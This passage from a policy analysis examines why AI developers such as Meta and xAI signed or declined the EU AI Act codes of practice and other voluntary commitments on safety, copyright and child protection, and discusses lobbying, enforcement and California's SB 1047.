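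The second draft put "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. Another clause would have required developers to carry out copyright checks on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobby paper in the German parliament's register, had recommended "reasonable efforts" for this duty. None of the five measures in the final copyright chapter deals with datasets from third parties, so developers got more than the paper had requested.

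Lobbying seems very likely to have had some influence, since the changes went in the direction developers wanted and in one case two companies submitted the same sentence. But this doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes. The chairs were hearing from many people and may have decided for themselves that some clauses were unworkable.

Developers didn't get everything they asked for. The unsigned paper also objected to mandatory risk assessment by third parties, but the final safety chapter still gives independent evaluators a role. After the third draft, Project DISCO, a technology industry association's site, complained that the drafting had gone "off track early in the process".

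The chairs had a reason to make concessions, because the code would look like a failure if the largest developers stayed out. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati thought that measuring success by big companies' signatures had invited those companies to weaken the text by threatening not to sign.

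### Meta's part in the drafting

Meta was reportedly invited to the developers' workshops, alongside Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not prove that it attended. A confidential Meta paper on the second draft, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, is better evidence that Meta took part in the drafting. In early 2025 Meta called that draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Such written objections are enough to count Meta as a drafter.

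Meta also criticised the code publicly as early as 4 February 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said at a Meta event in Brussels that it was "unworkable and infeasible" and put unnecessary hurdles in front of "Western open-source AI models". Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*, reported this as opposition to signing.

Accounts differ on how firm Meta's statement was. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February that it would not sign, which they took as a sign that its decision had little to do with the code's substance. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta said it would not sign without significant changes. A flat refusal five months before the final text existed would suggest that no drafting could have satisfied Meta, whereas a conditional refusal is ordinary bargaining. Agence Europe's *Following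 publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that, a day after the Commission published the final code, Meta and Google both said they wanted to study it before deciding. This fits the conditional version better, though Meta could have said it even if it had already decided.

Some of Meta's lobbying targeted the AI Act itself. The German Bundestag's lobby register entry, *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2025), shows that Meta's German subsidiary wrote to two ministries and to members of parliament in May and June 2025. It asked for a pause in implementing the Act, more time before enforcement, and a better fit with existing EU law on copyright and digital services. If Meta thought there was a fair chance of a pause, signing the code in July would have made little sense, because the code's main benefit is help with complying with the rules that Meta wanted to postpone.

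Meta kept lobbying on the code after refusing to sign it. The Bundestag's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026) records that on 5 September 2025 the same subsidiary asked the German economics ministry to support revising the code, along with the Commission's guidelines and templates for general-purpose models. Meta evidently thought the code was harming it, or soon would, even though the code was voluntary and it had not signed. This was most likely because officials would use the code to judge companies that had not signed. The request also suggests that the refusal was more than a gesture, since a company that only wanted to be seen refusing would gain little from a letter to a German ministry seven weeks later.

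### The refusal and its two grounds

Kaplan announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures, which he did not name, "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) and Kroet both carried the statement. Kaplan added that Meta shared European companies' fear that such over-reach would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the businesses that build on them.

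Of the measures he could have had in mind, outside evaluation is the clearest candidate for going beyond the Act. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model but not to let outsiders do so. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the code, a signatory must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including variants with minimal safety constraints, unless an equally safe model is already available. It must publish how it selects them. It may not take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure, and it must normally let them publish within 30 business days. The Act contains none of this detail. The code also requires forecasts of when a company's models will reach the next risk tier, which the Act does not.

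Whether this goes "far beyond" the Act depends partly on how the phrase is defined. A code has to add something to the Act to be useful. Because developers may comply in other ways, a measure in the code can exceed the legal minimum without changing the law. Kaplan was probably right that some measures are not necessary for compliance, but that alone is a weak reason to refuse to sign unless the company expects officials to treat the code's measures as the minimum.

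The outside-evaluation measure is also an odd reason for Meta to refuse to sign. The code accepts public distribution of a model as a form of access for evaluators, so a developer that publishes its weights has already done most of what the measure requires. Other parts of the safety chapter are harder for such a developer, because it cannot easily monitor or restrict how people use a model they have downloaded, or withdraw the model. Kaplan's complaint in February about open-source models applies well to these duties. But Article 55 itself covers open models with systemic risk, so Meta would face much of this problem whether or not it signed.

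Meta is unlikely to have objected to stopping a release because of unacceptable risk, since it had already promised at Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. The EU code also lets developers propose their own criteria, but the AI Office checks them. It sees the full framework and, since August 2026, can act on it. If something in the safety chapter put Meta off, supervision and paperwork seem more likely reasons.

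Legal uncertainty is easier to substantiate. Signatories promise "state-of-the-art" evaluations, suitable safety margins and enough outside evaluators, and nobody can say in advance what a regulator will accept. The copyright chapter leaves even more uncertainty, because a company can follow it in full and still lose in court. Rights holders were already suing AI developers over training data, and Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a library of pirated books. The unsigned lobby paper warned of "substantial liability risk" from the copyright clauses in the second draft. But the Act is at least as vague as the code, so a developer that doesn't sign still faces uncertainty and only avoids making written promises that a regulator or claimant could use against it.

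The Commission had tried to answer this criticism before the final text came out. A week after Meta and Google complained in February, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The Commission gave its formal answer on 1 August 2025, when it and the AI Board of member state representatives confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. This means that following the code is enough to satisfy the Act, but it does not address Kaplan's complaint that the code requires more than the Act does.

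Meta's stated reasons for not signing in July 2025 were close to its objections to the second draft, although the chairs had since softened or dropped several of the clauses that developers disliked most. This casts some doubt on those reasons, because if Meta objected only to particular clauses, its objections should have narrowed as the text changed. The remaining clauses may have been the ones Meta cared about, but it could easily have named them, and doing so would have been more persuasive.

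### Companies that objected and signed anyway

Google and Microsoft, like Meta, had told EU governments much the same thing: that the code went beyond the scope of the AI Act and would hurt innovation. Google had also cast doubt on whether it would take part. By 30 July 2025, both had committed to signing, as had OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. So a developer could sincerely believe that the code overreached and still agree to sign it.

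*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect smaller fines as well as lighter scrutiny. Meta could have had the same benefits, so the companies must have differed in how much they valued them or how much signing would burden them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models to European businesses, which have their own compliance obligations and probably prefer a supplier with a recognised way to comply with the Act. Meta earned its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away, so signing was probably worth less to it commercially. This explanation is inferred from the companies' businesses, not from anything they said.

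Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, and it signed the code, so open release did not rule out signing, whatever difficulties it caused. But Mistral is a French company with customers across Europe, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation.

American companies also had to consider the US administration, which accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some US companies had declined to sign to show support for a government increasingly hostile to EU digital rules. That may describe Meta, whose public statements addressed the whole direction of European policy as well as the code. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same government and signed, so political pressure can explain Meta's choice only if Meta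 cared about it more than they did.

As of 9 September 2026, the Commission's list includes 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Besides the developers already mentioned, these include Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European firms. xAI is listed separately because it signed only one chapter, and Meta is still not on the list.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the main Chinese developers, have not signed the code either, but their case differs from Meta's because there is no good evidence that they helped draft it. Corporate Europe Observatory names US and European companies among the workshop invitees and no Chinese ones, although it does not print the full list. A Chinese developer could have sent comments as one of the hundreds of other participants. Without a record of that, these companies belong with the outsiders who never joined, and their reasons may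 have little to do with the code's wording.

A company worried about lawsuits would be expected to decline quietly, and Apple, Hugging Face and SoftBank fit that description better than Meta does. All three were on the reported list of invitees, and none appears among the signatories. If any of them decided against signing, it did so much more quietly than Meta. But unlike Meta, they may not have needed the code. Hugging Face, for instance, is best known for hosting other people's models, and the duties fall on the company that provides the model.

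### Enforcement since August 2026

A developer that declined the code took little risk in the first year. The AI Act's duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Stan reported. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

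Its first formal requests for information, on 24 August 2026, covered safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

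Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen said some developers of advanced models got no request because officials had already been in close contact with them for months. She said the copyright questions went to companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

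Signing the code is not part of either criterion, though it could affect both. Signatories sit on a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, which is one way to stay in close contact. Only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter by early September, so at least ten of the more than 30 companies that received the Commission's questions had not. Some signatories may also have received them, since a company can sign the code and still fail to publish its training summary, which the code does not cover.

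There is no clear evidence yet that the Commission treats signatories more gently, although it has said it will. Mätzler described the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative in general. A fair test would compare two developers with similar models and records, only one of which had signed, but the names of the recipients are still confidential.

The content of the requests may matter more for Meta than who received them. Access for outside evaluators was the clearest example of a measure in the code that the Act does not spell out, and the Commission is now asking about it under the Act. Asking about access does not make it a requirement, and a developer might satisfy the AI Office with good internal testing. Even so, a company that feared a precedent would expect roughly this process, in which officials take an item from a voluntary text and ask companies about it as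 part of enforcing the law.

### The code that Meta did sign

In July 2026 Meta signed another EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. It helps companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires them to mark and label content that AI has generated or altered. The company's head of European public policy confirmed the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). In its 18 November update, the European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the 266 signatories.

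Meta's name appears only under Section 1, which covers companies that provide AI systems, and not under Section 2, which covers those that use them to publish content. This looks like the normal choice for a developer rather than a reservation, because the Commission invited organisations to sign the sections that apply to them, and Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI also appear only under Section 1.

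Meta still had reservations about EU rules. Reinisch warned against a growing array of labels that would overwhelm people and create "additional regulatory complexity for providers". Google had signed four days earlier with a similar warning, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026).

The two codes have a lot in common, which makes the comparison informative:

| | General-purpose AI code | AI-generated content code |
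|---|---|---|
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Authors | Independent experts | Independent experts |
| Duties it supports | Articles 53 and 55 | Article 50 |
| Main subjects | Model documentation, copyright, systemic risk | Marking, detection and labelling of content |
| Without a signature | Show compliance another way, mainly to the AI Office | Show compliance another way, to authorities in different member states |
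| Maximum fine under the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Meta's decision | Refused all three chapters | Signed Section 1 |

The 2026 code sets specific requirements, and an outsider could test most of them and show that a signatory had failed. Signatories must attach digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio and video. They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, the word fragments in which models process language. Each signatory must offer a free tool that detects its own marks, and must delete whatever people submit immediately after the check. By 2 February 2027, its detection must work with other companies' systems.

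Meta's acceptance of several precise promises counts against a broad version of the litigation explanation, on which developers avoid any promise precise enough for someone to prove a breach. The sums at stake were large. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, and 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $6.8 billion. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower version, in which the danger comes from precise promises on subjects where claimants are already in court, as they were over copyright in 2025 but not over watermarking in 2026.

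But copyright lawsuits do not easily explain the whole refusal. Meta could have signed the transparency and safety chapters and left out copyright, just as xAI left out two chapters. Either Meta also objected to something in the other chapters, or it thought a partial signature would bring it little credit. Kaplan's attacks on the treatment of open-source models suggest that Meta's objections went beyond copyright.

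The comparison also counts against the idea that Meta refuses EU codes on principle, or that it refused in 2025 mainly to please an audience hostile to regulation. Such an audience would presumably have disliked the 2026 signature too. But on 10 July 2026, before Meta signed, the Commission had preliminarily found it in breach of another law, the Digital Services Act, over the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram. Meta faced a possible fine of up to 6% of global turnover, and may have wanted to look cooperative. Competitive signaling could therefore explain both decisions, but only if Meta's most important audience had moved from Washington to Brussels.

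Timing may have influenced Meta's decision, but it does not seem to be the main reason. Fines were more than a year away in July 2025 and five days away in July 2026, so Meta may have waited in 2025 because it faced no immediate fines. If that were the main reason, Meta should also have signed the general-purpose code as enforcement approached, since it remained open for signature. In September 2026 Meta was listed as a signatory of only the other code, although the maximum fine was the same for both.

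The remaining explanation is mostly that the two codes require different things. Meta has labelled AI content since February 2024 and works with other companies on common technical standards through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Much of the 2026 code fit the direction Meta was already taking, although the free detection tool and text watermarking probably required new work. Signing was also worth more, because a company outside that code has to persuade authorities in different member states, one by one, that its own method is good enough, while a non-signatory to the general-purpose code deals mainly with a single office. In the model's terms, c was probably lower and r higher for the 2026 code.

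Plain disagreement, meaning objection to the cost and inconvenience of doing what the text requires, therefore explains Meta's conduct best. The risk of copyright lawsuits probably contributed. Meta's request for a revision after it had refused to sign, and the way the AI Office now asks about outside evaluation, give some support to the precedent explanation, but nothing shows how much precedent mattered to Meta in July 2025. Signaling may explain why Meta refused so loudly and so early when other companies kept their options open. Meta can still sign individual chapters of the code. If it signed everything except the copyright chapter, fear of lawsuits would look much more important than it does now, and if it signed only the copyright chapter, that explanation would be almost ruled out.

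## Commitments on copyright, intimate images and children

Meta declined all three chapters of the EU code, so it is hard to tell from that which subject it objected to. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that developers may have different reasons for declining commitments that protect other people's rights than for declining safety commitments.

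One hypothesis is that developers sign commitments against conduct that is already illegal and that they reject anyway, such as making sexual images of children. They would then decline commitments that could affect an ongoing dispute over money, such as the one over training models on copyrighted works.

### What the copyright chapter requires

The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. The Act also requires developers to detect and respect these reservations.

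The chapter, which the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces in full, turns this into five measures. A signatory undertakes to:

- write a single copyright policy, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it inside the company;
- avoid getting around paywalls and other technical barriers when it crawls the web, and skip websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers on a commercial scale;
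- obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone, and other widely adopted machine-readable ways of reserving rights;
- build safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and prohibit infringing uses in its terms (or, for an open-source model, warn about them in the documentation);
- give rights holders a point of contact, and act on their complaints within a reasonable time.

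None of this obliges a developer to pay anyone, and the chapter leaves the lawfulness of past training to the courts. It addresses pirate sites only by requiring crawlers to avoid them. Corporate Europe Observatory cited the view of Open Future, an NGO, that the third draft didn't cover downloading pirated books. The final measures don't clearly cover it.

Two passages could still worry a company that expects lawsuits. In the first, signatories "acknowledge" that EU copyright is based on prior consent unless an exception applies. This only restates the law, but signing it is awkward for a developer that argues elsewhere that it needs no permission. The second is the complaints procedure, which also covers breaches of the chapter's own commitments, a kind of complaint that only signatories can face.

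The chapter became stricter in some ways and looser in others late in the drafting. The law firm Freshfields found that unqualified commitments had replaced "best efforts" wording throughout. William Fry, an Irish law firm, gives the example of infringing websites, which earlier drafts asked developers only to make "reasonable efforts" to exclude. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, noted that the final version dropped a measure against "memorisation", in which a model stores training works closely enough to repeat them. The safeguards on outputs replaced that measure. A developer that would have accepted the March draft might therefore have found the July text harder to sign, even though the chairs had softened the code in earlier rounds.

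### xAI's reasons and its part in the drafting

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025. Its statement, carried in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), said that xAI "supports AI safety", that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an over-reach. It named no particular measure. The safeguards on outputs are a plausible candidate, because the Act singles out reservations of rights and does not mention outputs, but that is a guess.

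The objection was common in the industry. In a paper to the Swedish government, Business Europe, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but far less than copyright. Google and Microsoft complained that measures in the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof". Both signed the chapter, but Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code might slow AI in Europe.

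It is unknown whether xAI helped draft the code. The European Commission held its workshops for model developers under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what. Corporate Europe Observatory names many of the invitees, but not xAI. xAI may have attended or sent comments, but without a record of either, it does not count as a drafter. Its partial signature is therefore evidence of which clauses a developer finds hard to accept, but not of why a company would decline a text it had worked on.

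xAI still has to satisfy the Act on the two subjects it left out, by what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means".

### Copyright suits before and after the signature

The most-sued developers mostly signed, which suggests that fear of copyright suits did not decide who signed. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Updated Master List of All US Copyright Lawsuits v. AI* (2025) lists 47 American suits as of 7 July 2025, including three that plaintiffs had voluntarily dropped. At least 13 were against OpenAI, which signed the whole code. The same site's chart for that month, *Copyright lawsuits v. AI (worldwide)* (2025), shows no cases against xAI and one linked to Musk, a film company's suit against Tesla, Musk and Warner Bros.

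Anthropic's timing is even harder to reconcile with that explanation. On 17 July 2025 a judge allowed authors to sue it as a class over the use of their books, which greatly increased the possible damages. Anthropic committed to signing the code, including the copyright chapter, by the end of that month. It later proposed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, according to the running list in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024).

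The first suit over xAI's training came almost five months after the company's partial signature. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that on 22 December 2025 a group of writers sued six companies, including xAI, over pirated books. xAI replied to the reporters by email, "Legacy Media Lies". Publishers Weekly reported that in March 2026 the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul sued eight companies, including xAI. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* describes three more suits, from two publishers and a group of authors. On 7 December 2026 the New York Times sued for billions of dollars over the use of its articles, according to The Straits Times' *New York Times sues Musk’s SpaceXSI for copyright infringement over AI training* (2026), which uses the current name of the company behind Grok.

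Fear of being sued could still have influenced xAI's decision. In July 2025 it could see that its rivals were facing lawsuits, and it may have expected to be next. A company that has not yet been sued might also have more to lose from a new written promise than one already in court over its training data. But xAI did not give this reason, and its reply to the writers' suit doesn't suggest that it chooses its words with courts in mind. Its stated reason, that it disagreed with the commitments, fits at least as well. Signing some commitments and declining others may also have been good publicity for a company that wants to look serious about safety and hostile to regulation, though there is no direct evidence of that motive.

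Copyright doesn't explain everything xAI left out. xAI also declined the transparency chapter, which mainly commits signatories to documenting their models. That documentation covers training data, among other things, so copyright claimants might want to see it, but the link to money is less direct than in the copyright chapter.

The dispute over money was as active in late 2026 as in 2025. The number of American suits had reached 90 by March 2026, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), a round-up for a rights holders' group, listed eight new ones that month. The central legal question is whether training on protected works is "fair use", which needs no permission under American law. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that it is, because models learn from works without reproducing them. Publishers call training unlicensed copying that yields competing products.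 In September the parties asked a federal judge in Manhattan to decide the question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November.

### The British code that nobody could agree on

The EU chapter avoids the subject of payment. The British government tried to write a code that dealt with it.

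British copyright law already had an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. The government first proposed to extend it to all commercial uses, with no way for rights holders to contract out. The music and publishing industries objected strongly, so the government dropped the plan and turned to a voluntary code. In March 2023 it said that an AI company that committed to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence, Computer Weekly reported. *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (UK government, 2023) said that the code aimed to make licences for data mining "more available", and that ministers might legislate if the parties failed to agree.

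The Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright, chaired the working group from its first meeting on 5 June 2023. Wolters Kluwer's *UK’s short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI* names OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and IBM among the members on the technology side. Members on the rights holders' side included Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music, the Copyright Licensing Agency and the British Copyright Council. TNW's *UK fails to reach consensus on AI copyright code* (2024) adds Google DeepMind, the British Library and the Financial Times to the organisations that the office consulted. Getty was already suing Stability AI for copyright infringement at the time.

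Developers wanted easier access to material, and creators wanted to know what developers had used. According to Linklaters, a law firm, creators had rights in theory but needed more transparency to enforce them. Individual members' positions are not public, because these meetings also followed the Chatham House rule and the office released little beyond its terms of reference and a list of members. The Wolters Kluwer article makes an informed guess that members took familiar positions, with rights holders pushing for compulsory licensing and developers either wanting low flat fees or denying that training was copying at all.

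According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Financial Times reported on 5 February 2024 that the UK government had shelved the code of practice on copyright and AI. The next day the government conceded, without blaming either side, that the working group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Government confirms failure to reach agreement on copyright/AI Code of Practice* (2024). Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024) quotes more of the statement, which shows that rights holders were worried about large-scale use of their work and wanted to keep control over it.

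Developers and rights holders could both reasonably prefer no code to a bad one. A licensing code would have made developers pay for uses of copyrighted work that they hoped courts or Parliament would allow for free. Rights holders had just defeated a change in the law and could hope that judges would award them more than a negotiated fee. The government's threat to legislate was weak because neither side knew whom a new law would favour.

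Because there was no final text, the episode doesn't count as a refusal by any developer. Under the terms of reference, members were "not being asked to endorse outputs", either personally or for their employers. The rights holders could also block an agreement as easily as the developers could.

After the talks failed, the government said it would look for another approach, based on more openness about training data. It then ran a public consultation on copyright and AI, which asked, among other things, how rights holders could learn what material developers had used and how they had obtained it. By July 2025, two years after the first working group met, the government was again bringing the two sides together. UK government (2025) announced talks on 16 July about setting up new expert working groups. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister says this was the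 first of three initial meetings, held after Parliament debated a new data law. The groups had not yet settled their terms of reference.

### Child-safety principles

Developers were much more willing to sign a text about sexual images of children. On 23 April 2024, Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, published a set of "Safety by Design" principles. Thorn (2024) announced commitments from ten companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, had joined by March 2025, when Thorn (2025) published progress reports.

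Thorn explains that the principles cover a model's development, release and maintenance. Signatories commit, for example, to keeping abuse material out of their training data, stress-testing models to see whether they can produce it, and continuing to look for misuse after release.

Signing took more work inside companies than the subject might suggest. The project ran for about a year. In a conference session that Thorn recorded in July 2024, trust and safety leaders from Google and Invoke described how they got their own employers to commit. Stability AI agreed to publish progress updates once a year, while Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, agreed to do so every three months. Both said they agreed to this as members of the working group. These different schedules may have made it easier for companies with different risks to accept one text.

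Meta also took part, and its announcement presented the principles as an extension of more than a decade of work on online safety (Meta, 2024). Fifteen months later, Meta declined to sign the EU code. Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the principles and the code.

xAI is not on Thorn's list. In August 2026 it faced a proposed class action alleging that it knowingly lets Grok create sexual images of people without their consent, including children, and trains the model on the results, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. These are allegations. They make xAI's absence more noticeable, but nothing shows that it joined the discussions or that anyone asked it to sign, so it is not a case of a drafter declining.

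### Intimate images

On 12 September 2024 the Biden administration announced three undertakings against sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent, and against sexual images of children. White House (2024) gives a separate list of companies for each:

| Undertaking | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Source datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
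| Stress-test models repeatedly during development so that they do not produce such images | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Remove nude images from training datasets "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Common Crawl, which joined only the first commitment, is a repository of web data that others use to train models, not an AI developer. It had no models to test, so it did not join the second. The third may be more relevant to it, but it gave no public reason for not joining.

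The wording of the third undertaking is more informative, because this undertaking is the only one of the three about lawful material and the only one with an explicit exception. Nude photographs of consenting adults are lawful, and a medical model or one that draws human figures may need some. The companies promised to guard against abuse without reserving a right to decide when that was appropriate, but they reserved that right where the promise would have made them give up data they could legally use. This fits the first half of the hypothesis quite well.

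Google, Meta and Amazon had joined the White House's general commitments in 2023 but made none of these. The announcement credits Google with changes to its search engine and Meta with removing about 63,000 Instagram accounts involved in attempted sextortion. Both had accepted similar duties on training data and testing in the child-safety principles five months earlier, so those two commitments probably didn't keep them from signing. They may have objected to the clause on nude images or to the extension to adults, or they may have preferred to point to work on their own platforms.

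There is no basis for choosing between these explanations, or even for saying that the companies refused. ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* says the administration brokered the deal, but the public record doesn't show which companies the administration approached or who worked on the wording. The Center for Democracy and Technology and two other groups led a separate effort on voluntary principles, with its own working group, and taking part in that effort would not make a company a drafter of the White House text.

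### Who joined the discussions and who signed

| Text | Developers with a documented part | Signatories | Documented drafters that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU copyright chapter | Google, Microsoft, Meta and others | 21 companies, including Google and Microsoft | Meta |
| UK copyright code | OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft, IBM, Google DeepMind | No text to sign | None |
| Child-safety principles | Stability AI and Civitai, in the working group | Ten companies at first, later also Invoke | None known |
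| Intimate-image undertakings | Not public | Five developers for all three, Common Crawl for one | None known |

Across all four texts, Meta is the only documented drafter known to have declined, and it declined both the safety and copyright chapters. No developer is documented to have helped draft commitments on both safety and other people's rights, signed the safety part and refused the other. xAI would be such a case if records showed that it took part in the drafting.

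The hypothesis correctly predicts the response to the child-safety principles, but so does every other explanation. Producing sexual images of children is already a serious crime, so a promise to prevent it adds little litigation exposure and sets little precedent. But no developer publicly disagrees with the aim, and refusing to sign would have brought terrible publicity, so the principles would have attracted signatories even if illegality made no difference.

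The other half, that developers refuse when signing touches a live dispute over money, is wrong as it stands. Twenty-one companies signed the EU copyright chapter, including several of the most heavily sued. A narrower version fits the evidence better. Developers may accept rules about crawling, outputs and complaints while they fight over payment, but resist a text that would settle the payment itself. The EU chapter they signed left payment to the courts, whereas talks on the British code, which would have tied signing to licences, collapsed. But that is a single failed negotiation, in which rights holders also had a veto, and the narrower version doesn't explain why xAI and Meta turned down the EU chapter, which sets no price.

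The British talks suggest one difference between copyright and safety commitments. Copyright has organised claimants who want a share of the revenue and can sue if they don't get it, whereas most of the people a safety clause protects have no representation in the negotiations and no payment to claim. Drafters of a copyright code therefore have to satisfy both the claimants and the developers.

The EU may yet provide a better test. On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that found existing EU law insufficient for licensing protected works to AI developers. The European Commission welcomed the resolution in its reply that July (European Commission, 2026). If a later version of the copyright chapter included licensing terms, the developers that signed the present one would have to decide whether to agree to pay for protected works as well as follow procedures.

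## Bills and statements addressed to governments

Unlike signing a code, endorsing a bill or a statement asking a government to act commits a company to almost nothing. If the bill passes, it binds the company whether or not the company endorsed it. So a developer that helps shape such a text and then withholds its endorsement is very unlikely to be worried about lawsuits over a broken promise.

The model of the decision to sign needs a small change for these cases, because the costs and benefits of compliance now depend on whether the law passes. Let b be what the developer would gain from the law, c what it would cost to comply, and q how much an endorsement raises the chance that the law passes. Endorsing is then worth s + q(b − c), where s is still the effect on reputation. The benefit b now includes rivals' restraint, because an endorsement can help bring it about.

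Suppose b = 25, c = 15 and an endorsement raises the law's chance of passing by five percentage points. The expected gain from endorsing, q(b − c), is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which even a small reputational loss would outweigh. Amendments can be worth much more. If the law has an even chance of passing and the developer gets a clause removed that would have cost it 6, it saves 3 on average and keeps that saving even if it later declines to endorse. On these illustrative numbers, a developer should work hard on the wording and then choose its public position mainly for its audience, unless it believes its endorsement could decide the outcome.

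### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. The state attorney general could have sued a developer before any harm occurred.

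On 23 July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators amended it. It argued mainly that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe good practice. It wanted the state to let companies write their own safety plans and to punish companies that had no plan or lied about theirs. Otherwise, the state would rely on deterrence. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the company's plan in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

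Deterrence works less well for harms this large. The bill covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and a company that caused something much worse might be unable to pay for it. A developer that expects bankruptcy to limit its losses has less reason to be careful than one that expects to pay in full. Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state intervene when a catastrophe was imminent, but officials would have had to recognise the danger in time.

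An Assembly committee amended the bill on 15 August. It removed the perjury provision and the new agency, and stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless harm had happened or was imminent. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, but not all.

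Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had asked for. He judged that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said Anthropic was not certain of this. He was still worried about enforcement before harm occurs, through audits and court orders, about state officials' remaining powers to issue guidance, and about the breadth of the whistleblower provisions. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the letter was not an endorsement.

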